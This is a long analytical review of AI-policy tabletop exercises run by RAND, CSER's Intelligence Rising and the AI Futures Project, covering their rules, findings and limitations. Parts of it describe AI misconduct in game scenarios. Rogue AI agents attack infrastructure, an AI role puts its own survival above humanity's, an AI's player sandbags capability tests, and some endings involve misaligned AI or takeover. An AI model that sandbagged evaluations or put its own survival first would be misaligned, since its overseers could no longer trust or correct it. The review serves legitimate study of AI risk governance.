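Analysts made up 33 of the 50 players, and only the last of the four groups consisted entirely of people with government experience. The officials came from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, and the former officials included deputy secretaries. Smith and colleagues do not report the officials' answers separately. But any point that came up in all four runs was raised by both the mostly junior analysts of run 3 and the officials of run 4, so it probably does not depend on who was playing.

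The crisis begins with an attack of unknown origin on computer-controlled machines, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and an intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world.

All four groups spent time on that question because their other answers depended on it. If China had done it, the players regarded it as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also discourage China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread. The United States would have struggled to mobilise against China while also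 asking for its close cooperation.

Players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and their uncertainty made them more willing to act aggressively and to accept disruption to prevent further attacks.

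The players had trouble planning a shutdown because they did not know which machines were most at risk, whether the government could switch them off selectively, or whether it could switch them off at all. Private companies own and operate most of the machines they had in mind, and many of the robots might be imported. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since a compromised machine might not respond to a command sent over the network. In two runs, backcasting led players to worry about how such switches would affect security and civil rights. When asked which infrastructure to protect first, the players defaulted to the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors.

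A week of game time then passes, and the players learn that AI agents did it. Nobody controls these agents, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and in some cases taken over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they never communicate with the players.

Every group wanted to fight back, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They wanted a way to capture and study copies of the AI, and noted that private companies employ most of the people who could do this. They also wanted rules of engagement for this kind of opponent, a private channel to Beijing, and some kind of psychological analysis to work out the agents' goals and how to talk to them. Some thought the country would need to keep developing AI through the crisis, because only AI could defend it against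 such an attack.

Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither settled the matter. Some players thought citizens might help by destroying dangerous machines, as a form of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed and could make the crisis worse.

The attribution result is the firmest of these findings, since all four groups reached it and it follows from the logic of the situation, but it may have little to do with AI. The 1995 players had already faced attackers they could not identify and had seen that the line between law enforcement and national defence depends on who the attacker is. AI adds the possibility of a culprit that acts on no one's behalf, in which case the obvious suspect can be the most useful ally. A group that wrongly blames that suspect in the first week may have ruined its chances of cooperating with it in the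 second.

RAND writes the second briefing in advance, so the news is the same whether the players advised the president to call Beijing or to send the fleet to the Taiwan Strait. In a Cold War game, the control group would have decided how the Chinese interpreted the fleet's arrival, and the American team would have had to ask for help from a government it had just threatened. The Robot Insurgency players can say they regret their earlier advice, but they don't have to deal with its consequences.

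The players also did not have to work out who was responsible, the question they cared about most, because the answer is in the second briefing. A real president might get conflicting assessments for months, and some of the evidence could be false, especially if an AI agent had reasons to stay hidden.

### Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and a European version

Players in Robot Insurgency disagreed because they lacked a fact, while players in Two Moonshots mostly disagreed about what AGI is and how dangerous it would be. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the game. In the first turn, American intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts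 to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

The players first had to decide whether to believe China's timetable, which assumed that AGI was within reach, and the company's claim, which it had an obvious interest in making. They then argued about what was holding American companies back. They often favoured investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified government data.

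The deeper disagreement was over what would happen if China built AGI first. Players who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted the government to move quickly, skipping its normal procedures if necessary. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players' views on how long the government had to act also depended on how they defined AGI.

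These findings usefully identify divisions among American policy experts, much like the schools of thought that Millot and colleagues were looking for in 1993. But they can't establish which side is right, because whether an understanding with China is possible depends largely on China. The players who proposed one had no Chinese side to propose it to, and those who wanted to hold China back did not find out how it would respond.

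No one plays the AI company either. It appears only in a briefing, so it cannot bargain over what it will disclose, play one agency off against another or threaten to take its model elsewhere. Predd and colleagues found that players wanted a framework for dealing with AI companies. Having someone play a company that wanted the money without the supervision would be one way to learn what such a framework has to withstand.

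*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts, the largest set of runs with a published player count. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to make similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only made an old one easier to carry out, and about whether to restrict AI models or go after the people likely to misuse them. They most wanted better surveillance to detect outbreaks early, which would be just as useful against a natural virus.

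That result resembles the steps the Robot Insurgency players favoured regardless of who was responsible. Groups that do not know how a new threat works seem to choose measures that would help against several threats. This may well be sensible policy, but it also means that the exercises can produce a fairly conventional list of things to buy even when the scenario is extraordinary.

RAND has also used the method with other governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Fifteen to 20 senior officials played a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly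 backed and funded the company that made it.

The choice of company gave the players a conflict of interest. Acting against FlowGPT meant admitting that their government had made a mistake and damaging a firm it regarded as a national asset. They also could not independently judge how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, they spent time debating whether they were in one.

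In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, meaning that anyone could download and run it. Pressuring FlowGPT's maker, the players' main option until then, would no longer have solved the problem. The designers got some of the effect of an opponent without having one by guessing how the players would try to solve the first problem and writing a second in which that solution fails. A Cold War control group could discard a prepared response when a team did something unexpected, but the Day After designers have to guess correctly before the players arrive.

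Having just seen what happens when governments lack information from AI developers, the players concluded that governments should use public funding and purchasing to get more of it. This sounds reasonable, but no one in the room could turn down the money on a developer's behalf, so the exercise didn't test whether developers would accept it.

### When executives replace officials

RAND has also changed the roles players take. Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a discussion page about the RAND report of that name, describes exercises in which players acted as business and civil society leaders dealing with problems arising from AI. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used observations from five RAND exercises, interviews and published research to ask what such leaders could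 do about the risks of very advanced AI.

They started from the premise that governments probably cannot manage these risks in time, because private companies do most of the advanced work, the technology changes faster than the rules, and many of the effects appear in places the state does not run. In the other scenarios, by contrast, the players act as the government and have to deal with the companies.

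The recommendations differ accordingly. The officials in Robot Insurgency wanted emergency powers and technical capabilities, such as shutdowns, counterattacks, backup systems and a line to Beijing. Cibralic and colleagues recommended measures organisations could take under existing laws and market conditions, mostly before any crisis. AI developers and large cloud providers could set up separate risk departments, with a formal route for passing warnings upwards, and document why they believe a system is safe. A smaller firm that only uses AI could put a named executive in charge, list where it uses AI, and make sure a person can override the system when the consequences are serious.

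Large customers, investors and insurers could make safety profitable by asking about it before they buy, invest or insure. Employers, unions, charities and professional bodies could retrain workers, help communities prepare for disruption and give people reliable information about AI. The officials in the other exercises worried about panic and vigilantes, but they mainly thought of the public as an audience for government messages.

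The change of players does not explain all of this, because RAND also changed the question from what the president should do this week to what, if anything, people outside government can do. The recommendations also draw on interviews and published research, so there is no way to tell how many came from the exercises. Still, the comparison suggests that the other scenarios produce answers about government partly because they place players in a government meeting.

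RAND had already brought industry into the method in 1995, when it invited people from telecommunications and information systems firms to play alongside officials because the firms owned part of the networks under attack. Executives in the room can explain what a company is able to do, but representing a separate company with its own secrets and plan would require a second team.

### What one table cannot show

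RAND has reasonable grounds for not using a second, opposing team. It would require more players, someone to rule on how the teams' moves interact, and much more than two hours. Groups that started with the same crisis would end up facing different situations, so the researchers could no longer say that all four had addressed the same question. To identify what the government lacks, many short exercises with varied players are probably better than a few long ones with an opponent.

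Using a single team is a problem because several of the recommendations depend on how somebody else would react. Jones would use a single playing team only when the main difficulty lay within one government. That fits parts of these scenarios, such as working out who has the authority to shut down a power station or whether to believe a company's claim, but it fits the confrontation with China badly. The Cold War games kept teams apart, so they could misread each other. American players sitting together can disagree about what Beijing wants, but there is no team playing China to misread them.

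Leaving out a team for the AI is easier to justify, at least in Robot Insurgency, because nobody knows what an uncontrolled AI agent would want. If a player made up its motives, the others might learn only what that player imagined. But a team playing the AI does not need realistic motives to be useful. Every group in the second turn proposed large-scale coordination with companies, allies and other organisations. According to Smith and colleagues, players in only one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks this would require. Anyone assigned to play the agents would have thought of listening in.

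RAND also tells players to assume that little has changed by the time of the scenario. It generally sets scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead and keeps politics, technology and known vulnerabilities about as they are on the day of play, apart from any changes specified in the scenario. Robot Insurgency was set even sooner, in late 2025 to early 2026, for players who met from spring 2025. Smith and colleagues chose the short interval because AI improves so quickly that they wanted to explore crises that could happen soon. The short interval also keeps the players' knowledge useful. Players in the MIT games habitually filled gaps in the scenario with present conditions, and RAND makes this a rule.

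The rule is most misleading where AI itself would have changed the background conditions. In Robot Insurgency, AI agents can spread across the world and seize factories, but the defenders have roughly the tools and weaknesses of 2025. A country that could build such agents might also use AI to find and fix security flaws in its networks, or it might have handed over so many tasks to AI that shutting anything down would be far more disruptive. The rule excludes both possibilities unless a scenario writer adds them. It also settles part of the result in advance, because the organisers told players to assume that vulnerabilities would be about the same as today's, and many players concluded that current capabilities would be inadequate against such an attack.

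Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again with players who can identify the attacker quickly, or in a version where the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. They may also give players finished response plans to criticise. If groups with fast attribution call Beijing instead of preparing for war with China, RAND will have better evidence that the capability is worth paying for. A Cold War control group could not easily have made that comparison, because its second game would have followed a different course from its first. RAND's comparison would be imperfect too, since the researchers made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between the original four runs, and new runs would need a similar mix of players. Even a well-matched comparison would show only what Americans decide to do once they know who attacked them, and whoever wrote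 the second briefing would still decide whether China answers the call.

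## Intelligence Rising: adding companies and a technology tree

Intelligence Rising gives companies their own teams, whereas in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario an American AI company asks the government for support but nobody plays the company. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology firms. Over about four hours, they compete to build "radically transformative AI", the designers' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Fixed rules govern the teams' research, and a facilitator judges nearly everything else.

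### From free play to fixed rules

The game goes back to July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford tried out a role-play about AI strategy with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's web page *Intelligence Rising*.

Avin spent the next two years developing the exercise with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) described more than 30 games with three to 70 participants. Players could be presidents, generals, technology executives, campaigners or United Nations officials, and they could attempt anything. They negotiated and took public and private actions, and the facilitator then told them how the world had changed over the next year or two.

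To keep players from being too cautious, the designers gave them a rule of thumb that about one action in ten should be one they think the real actor has only a 10 per cent chance of taking. If players always choose the most likely action, a game with dozens of decisions will contain fewer surprises than the real world does.

In one game in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By the end of the game, in 2035, AGI had been built, and confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. Unemployment was 17.1 per cent, a universal basic income was in place, and China was planning a small city on Mars.

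Games this varied were good for exploring, but Avin and colleagues had trouble finding patterns in them. They also wanted the game to raise certain questions, such as when a research project goes secret, how companies weigh risky research against profitable products, and whether governments pay for harm caused by their national champions. CSER adds that codifying the game let more kinds of people take part fully and made it easier to run. Without rules, the result of every action had depended on what the facilitator believed about the world.

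RAND's Day After designers had solved a similar problem by leaving out the opposing team, but the Intelligence Rising designers kept the opposing teams and standardised the roles and the research instead. The first complete structured version of the game came out of a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019.

The free-form games also influenced the choice of teams. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, reported that teams which could neither do advanced AI research nor regulate it had few available actions and rarely changed the outcome. A game that normally continues until somebody builds transformative AI is bound to make such teams look marginal, though they may be marginal in the real world as well.

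The designers do not claim any RAND format as their model. CSER traces the game to the "serious games" that policymakers and organisations use for planning, and traces those to military war games. The 2019 paper starts this history with the Prussian army and mentions later games about diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations. Its cyber example is a 1990s RAND report that came out of a Day After exercise. The 2025 paper recommends Peter Perla's *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) and borrows a classification of policy games from Elizabeth Bartels's 2020 dissertation at RAND's graduate school. It also credits RAND's Herman Kahn with pioneering scenario analysis.

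Neither paper cites Goldhamer, Speier, Bloomfield or Jones. The 2025 paper cites Schelling, but only for an article about climate negotiations. The designers clearly drew on war gaming in general, but the papers show no connection to the RAND and MIT political games beyond a resemblance.

### The rules

The first structured version had eight players in four teams. Each of the two government teams had a president and a defence minister. The company teams, Tencent (a Chinese technology firm) and Alphabet (Google's parent company), each had a chief executive and a head of the company's AI laboratory. Later games sometimes used Baidu or Microsoft.

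Every team has scores for soft power (persuasion and influence), hard power (military force), cyber power and budget. Each team also has a stock of AI "talent", which originally meant researchers and later included data and computing power.

A turn represents two years of game time and takes about half an hour. Teams first negotiate with one another. Each team then chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players can describe, such as a tax, treaty, blockade or recruitment drive. The designers limit teams to two actions to create what they call an "attention economy", in which a government that uses one action on an election and the other on a trade dispute has none left for regulating AI.

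Each team separately decides what its talent will work on. As in the Cold War games, teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves all the moves together. A team can keep a policy action or its research secret, and the facilitator then tells that team the result privately. At least one of a team's two policy actions must be public, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the online version.

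The technology tree limits what the teams can research. It is a diagram in which each box is an AI technology, and a team must make progress on earlier technologies before starting later ones. Each technology also makes certain products and capabilities available. The slides show three sample cards from the first level of language AI. "General Language Model" is a research paper that gives its team one more unit of talent, "Prompt Continuation" is a product worth one point of budget, and "Automated Propaganda" is a capability worth one point of soft power.

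To determine whether research succeeds, a team rolls one six-sided die for each unit of talent on a project. In the online version, a five or six counts as a success. If one success is enough to finish a project, *n* units of talent have a 1 − (2/3)ⁿ chance of finishing it, which is 33 per cent with one unit, 70 per cent with three and 91 per cent with six. Under that assumption, a company with six units would do better to run two projects with three units each than to put all six into one, unless it needed a particular technology urgently.

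The facilitator resolves policy actions without such a formula, by considering the relevant scores and usually rolling dice, and then tells the players what happened. Hacking a rival depends on a team's cyber power, for example, and influencing legislation depends on its soft power. Another score tracks how stable the world is. It was called "world chaos" in the first version and later became "global stability", which starts at seven out of ten.

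### An invented turn

The following turn is invented, including the scores and dice rolls. It assumes that one success completes a research project. In the previous turn, both companies finished the General Language Model.

| Team | Policy actions | Research |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Public: more visas for AI researchers. Public: lighter regulation for Alphabet, which has promised to share its safety work | Two units on AI safety |
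| China | Public: a proposed treaty against AI propaganda. Secret: an operation to find out what Alphabet is researching | Two units on AI safety |
| Alphabet | Public: a new laboratory in Europe to attract talent. Public: a promise to share its safety work | Three units on Prompt Continuation. Two units, in secret, on the next level of language AI |
| Tencent | Public: university scholarships. Secret: security engineers lent to the Chinese government | Four units, in secret, on Automated Propaganda |

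The facilitator starts with the research. Alphabet's three public dice come up two, five and three, so it finishes its product and gains a point of budget. The two secret dice come up six and one, and the facilitator privately tells Alphabet that it has reached the second level. Tencent rolls one, four, two and three and gets nothing, which happens about one time in five with four dice. Each government rolls two dice for its safety work, and only the Americans succeed.

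The Chinese operation is harder to resolve because no card gives the difficulty of breaking into Alphabet. The facilitator notes that China has more cyber power than Alphabet and the help of Tencent's engineers, and gives China five dice. The roll produces two successes, which could mean that the hackers learned only that the secret project exists, or that they copied the work for Tencent to use. The facilitator decides that they learned of the project. A different facilitator could reasonably have given Tencent the technology, which would have changed the rest of the game.

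The facilitator then describes the world two years later. The visas have brought Alphabet another unit of talent. Prompt Continuation has filled the internet with convincing false stories, and nobody acted against them, so global stability drops from seven to six.

The Chinese government now knows that Alphabet has a more advanced model than it has announced. The American government doesn't know this and has just relaxed its regulation because Alphabet promised to be open about safety. In a Cold War game with two government teams, one government could easily deceive the other, but there was no separate team that could deceive its own government.

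### Online play and later versions

After a second workshop in February 2020, the designers moved the game online because of the pandemic. They began testing the online version that April, using Google Slides for the game materials and Discord, a chat service, for the conversations.

They also simplified the technology tree. Players of the first version had often found the number of research options overwhelming and chosen at random, settled for something good enough or headed straight for a distant technology. The online tree has two lanes, one for language and the ability to model the world and one for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, research leads to two kinds of radically transformative AI. One is AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues goals of its own accord. The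 other is comprehensive AI services, a broad collection of specialised systems that together can do as much as AGI.

The designers also added "concerns", which are preset harmful side effects of particular AI applications. The false stories in the invented turn are an example. Players can use policy actions to reduce concerns.

The biggest change may have been the formal conditions for winning and losing. A team wins if it safely develops AGI or comprehensive AI services, or if one of its four scores stays at least three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if someone develops transformative AI without enough safety measures. Keeping the peace for a decade does not count as a win. In the free-form games, players had tried to bring about the world their actor would want, which could include a peaceful stalemate.

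In-person games resumed in 2022. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players in the same room were less distracted and often thought of more creative actions, and that facilitators could follow the whole story more easily without private messages and parallel video calls.

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which reflects newer research on how to govern the most advanced AI. A list of workable policies might have helped earlier government teams, who often struggled to think of effective regulation. It could also narrow the free-form half of the game, since players given options tend to choose among them. The 2025 study leaves out the games with a policy tree, so it cannot show which effect is stronger.

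Alongside the online, tabletop and board-game versions, CSER still lists two free-form role-plays, one for large groups and one for training AI researchers and high-level decision-makers. This fits the reasons for codifying the game, since rules help people who don't know what the head of an AI laboratory can do, and experts can supply much of that knowledge themselves.

By March 2025, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, the company teams could be OpenAI or the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, and larger groups could add another company. A full game took four to five hours and an abbreviated one about three. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the designers had spent a lot of time on a shorter version and "it just doesn't work". RAND's exercise can finish in two hours partly because its players have no rivals to negotiate with.

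One player made a simpler game after taking part in Intelligence Rising. The forum post *agi development role playing game* describes this version, which keeps the two governments and two companies, gives every team secret goals, and adds a team for the AI alignment community, the researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It has no technology tree, so the game makers write new scenarios after each three-year round. The designers of Intelligence Rising had found that teams like the added one rarely affected the result.

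CSER evaluates the exercise through surveys before and after play, observation during the game and the facilitators' assessments. In their 2025 paper, Gruetzemacher and colleagues said that a separate evaluation using surveys and interviews was under way. Until that evaluation is published, their claim that the game changes players' beliefs is based on the facilitators' impressions.

### What happened in 43 games

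The 2025 study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Its findings combine the reflections of three facilitators, who had also designed the game. Most sessions outside conferences had 8 to 12 participants, and at least 39 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

When companies did all their research in public, they almost always ended up racing. They poached one another's researchers and favoured projects that would attract more. Company players spent a lot of time telling governments how important AI safety was, but as they approached transformative AI they either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to share the cost. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy transformative AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team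 ever did.

This is the study's most striking result, since many of the players already knew about the risks. But the game's design contributes to it. Safety research competes with other work for the same talent, a team that waits may lose to a rival, and the game is nearly over by then. Players also face no real consequences if the AI destroys the world. The games therefore show that knowing about a danger does not make people wait when the incentives are this strong, but they are weak evidence of how often a real company would take the same risk.

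The facilitators also found that games often went better when players paused development before anyone had built transformative AI. This fits with the refusals to wait, since a pause is easier to agree on when no player is one turn from winning.

Often more than one team reached transformative AI in the final turn. The facilitator then rolled separately for each system's safety, and the ending went badly if any of them was unsafe. If two systems each had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, both would be safe only 64 per cent of the time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this "winners take all", because a race may not leave one winner in control.

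Chinese companies and the Chinese government usually acted as a single team, although the organisers had presented them as separate ones. Their players often spent most of the turn at the same table planning joint actions. American companies generally sided with their government too, but they wanted something in return and hid more from it. Late in the game, the Chinese government often nationalised its company, while the American government usually formed some kind of partnership in which the company kept the final say over deployment.

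The shared Chinese table came from the players, so it is decent evidence of how people in these circles imagine China. The difference in nationalisation came partly from the facilitators, who made American teams pass extra checks for opposition in Congress or a challenge in court when they tried to take over a company. These obstacles are reasonable to include, but they mean the designers cannot treat the difficulty of American nationalisation as a finding.

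The same problem affects the study's findings on Chinese caution. The facilitators saw Chinese government teams give safety a high priority, and over the years they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. But most players came from Europe and the United States. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that players' confidence in a role is a good guide to their accuracy, and RAND's researchers had similar doubts about Americans playing Soviet leaders in the 1960s. The games would be better evidence about China if people who know its government well had played the Chinese roles.

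Stealing AI secrets was among the most common actions in all the games. Targets included algorithms and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who copies the weights can run the system. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in cyber power late in the game while the other led in research. The bloc that was behind in research could then steal what it had failed to develop, sometimes even after a company and its government had combined their defences. Victims often had no warning and learned in the last turn that their rival had stolen years of research.

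The game's design partly explains this, because every team had a cyber score and could act in secret. Stealing was also less visible than moving troops, and players seemed to regard it as less of a breach of international norms. But teams could have spent more of their actions on defence, and many did not think of it until too late. That is probably a useful lesson for the players even if the dice made theft too easy.

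In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked to keep the leader from finishing. The attacks were mostly cyber operations or conventional force, but players used nuclear weapons in a few games. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and take over its advanced chip factories. This slowed American companies but didn't stop them.

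Gruetzemacher and colleagues give a plausible reason for the attacks. If the first state to build transformative AI may permanently dominate all the others, the runner-up can see its rival's success as a threat to its existence. An attack then looks justified even if the rival has taken safety seriously. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often requires an advance agreement that whoever builds the technology first will leave other states their independence. They also admit that nobody knows how to hold a country to that promise once it has the technology.

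The end of the game also makes attacking more attractive. A team about to lose has no reason to save its forces, and nobody will play the years after the war. The players in the RAND social scientists' game, who never used nuclear weapons, were not racing towards a finish line. Real leaders might believe they were in such a race, which would make the result worrying, but players of Intelligence Rising believe it because the race is built into the rules.

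Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly, and when they did, at least one team usually broke the agreement. Facilitators sometimes asked each party in secret whether it would comply or cheat, and told it how hard cheating would be given the effort the teams had put into verification. This is a fair way to test a treaty, but it also suggests cheating to every team when cheating would benefit it most.

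American elections, which are held every two turns using dice, caused further trouble. A change of party, particularly from Democrat to Republican, often broke the previous administration's agreements. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, and that portrayals of a new Republican president varied widely.

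Governments reacted slowly in most games. Some worried about disinformation and data protection while companies were close to transformative AI. Global stability typically fell from seven to two or three by the fourth turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the game so that companies get ahead and create problems for governments unless governments act early. The informative result is that players still failed to act early, even though many of them knew the subject well.

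### What the tree and the judge decide in advance

A technology tree makes games comparable by fixing what players can discover. In this tree, transformative AI is at the end of a path that a few companies can complete in a decade or so, and safety consists of separate technologies that someone has to choose to research. A game with those premises can teach players about racing and neglecting safety, but it cannot test whether progress might stall, or whether making AI safer might also make it more useful, so that companies would do the safety work anyway.

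The rules also push teams along the path. The online rules require a team to assign all its talent every turn, so a company that wants to slow down can move its researchers to products or safety but cannot leave them idle. Avin and colleagues noticed in 2019 that players nearly always kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even when earlier advances had proved dangerous.

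The designers deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality. They wanted players to take rapid change seriously, and a short scenario kept the political world familiar. In 2019 they said such speed was "in no way certain" and that they told players so at every debrief. By 2025 they reported, with some dismay, that the accelerated schedule had been surprisingly accurate. This supports their technology tree as a forecast, but it does not make the players' wars and treaties any more likely.

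The game was less accurate about companies. It represented only large firms, and start-ups appeared as sudden events between turns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups were producing many of the best AI systems by 2024 and that the game had not captured the rise of open models such as those from Mistral and Meta. Strong open models might mean much less of the espionage that dominated these games, because nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download. A treaty might also have to cover far more actors.

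The other main limitation is having a single judge. During a turn, one facilitator may have to decide whether a research shortcut would work, how a company's shareholders would respond, and what China would do about a blockade. At POLEX II, up to ten people at a time worked on the umpires' rulings, and they had hours to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that their facilitators differed on matters such as nationalisation and how safe an advanced AI system was, and those rulings can determine who wins.

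They also recognise that the people who designed, ran and reported on the game may have pushed its stories in particular directions. The three facilitators were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and regularly discussed their games. This made their judging more consistent, but it also makes their agreement on a pattern weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

Dice do not remove this influence, because somebody has to set the odds. Even when all the teams agreed to wait until they could build transformative AI safely, and kept to the agreement, a roll usually still decided the outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that nobody should accept leaving humanity's survival to dice. They have a point about the real world, but the roll represents the designers' uncertainty about AI safety, which playing more games cannot reduce.

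The designers considered a full-scale war game with more actors and judges. This would probably be more realistic, but it could take a year to prepare, by which time the technology might have changed. They suggest narrower games about particular risks, and want other teams to design and run their own AI role-plays so that the results can be compared. A simpler check would be to give several facilitators the same written moves and see how much their rulings differ. If only half of them let the US government nationalise Alphabet, for example, the outcome of the game would depend on the facilitator.

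## The AI Futures Project exercise: someone plays the AI

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one participant plays the AI. RAND's players only hear about the AI in a briefing, and in Intelligence Rising the AI is a technology that the companies build.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, directs the AI Futures Project. Its best-known work is AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon produces superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to the project's *About Us* page, more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people informed the writing of AI 2027, and the exercise now starts partway through that story. The project reports more than 30 runs. A game that ends much as AI 2027 does is weak support for the forecast, because the forecasters learned from the early games and then based the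 later ones on the forecast.

### Four hours in one room

A standard game takes four hours and has eight to 14 players. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event page for a local session run by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, gives the clearest outline of the procedure. Players take the roles of the US government, China, the leadership and safety team of a leading AI company, the press and public, and the AIs. Each player should do what their actor would really do, given what it knows and wants. A turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months of game time. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain.

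Seven such turns would leave half an hour of a four-hour session for everything else and would cover between seven and 21 months.

The roles change from game to game. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), by the AI researcher Steven Adler, describes a session with a dozen players. Other players took the roles of the American president and the president's chief of staff, and one played the entire "AI safety ecosystem". In other games, players have imitated particular people, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Imitating real people brings back the characters that Bloomfield and Schelling removed from the MIT games, along with the arguments over leaders' behaviour that Jones warned about.

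The standard game starts in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that is better at coding than any human, and China has stolen its weights and is running its own copy. Research is speeding up inside the companies on both sides. The AI Futures Project chose this moment because it is the last point in AI 2027 that the forecasters consider close to a robust prediction. They also think governments are unlikely to make major interventions before then but will consider extreme moves afterwards. Starting there skips the years in which a government could prepare. Some of RAND's exercises use backcasting to examine those years.

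The scenario's date has moved with the forecast. A game in November 2024 depicted a takeoff (a rapid acceleration of AI progress) in 2026. The Montréal session begins in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that events were moving at roughly 65 per cent of the speed predicted in AI 2027. Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028 for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

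Once play begins, the AI improves each round at the pace of the AI 2027 forecast. Kokotajlo summarised that forecast in an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security: autonomous coding agents surpass humans in early 2027, and their work speeds up AI research until it is completely automated. Companies in Intelligence Rising roll dice for each advance and can fail, but in this exercise the advances arrive on schedule unless the players do something drastic, such as agreeing to a pause or destroying data centres, so most runs end with the development of superintelligence. The players have more influence over who controls the AI when it arrives and how carefully they have checked it.

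The endings otherwise vary widely. In some games governments let the leading company take power, and in others the AI turns out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war. *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, an interview with Kokotajlo on the Win-Win podcast, also discusses why so many games end with one person taking over the world. The project has not given counts for these endings, so outsiders cannot tell how common each one is.

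The game depends heavily on the facilitator, as Intelligence Rising does, but it has no technology tree or set of scores to help the facilitator. One participant wished the game could respond accurately to players' more inventive strategies, and felt that what was possible depended on how much time the game master had for quick rulings. A facilitator with a dozen players has to work out the effects of all their actions within the half hour. Jones gave a control group three to four hours to do this for two teams.

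### What the AI's player knows and does

A dice roll at the start decides whether the AI in a given game has values like those of humans. The organisers leave this to chance because they think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. In Adler's game, the roll gave the AI values unlike those of humans. It was not evil, but Adler had to put its survival ahead of what was right for humanity whenever the two conflicted. In a later game, the player drew the AI's goals from a range that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two.

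The other players do not know the result. In one game, the Western powers' AI was aligned, but each time they tested its abilities, its player declared that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The Western players were horrified and assumed it was working against them. After the game, the AI's player explained that it had been making sure the world had a smooth transition. In another game, all the AIs were misaligned, but they faced the same alignment problem as the humans, and they refused to build smarter successors because they did not think they could control them.

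Because the roll is secret, the human players have to act on what they see of the AI's behaviour, and an aligned AI can behave in ways that look like treachery. If the players knew that the AI was a villain, they would only have to decide how to stop it.

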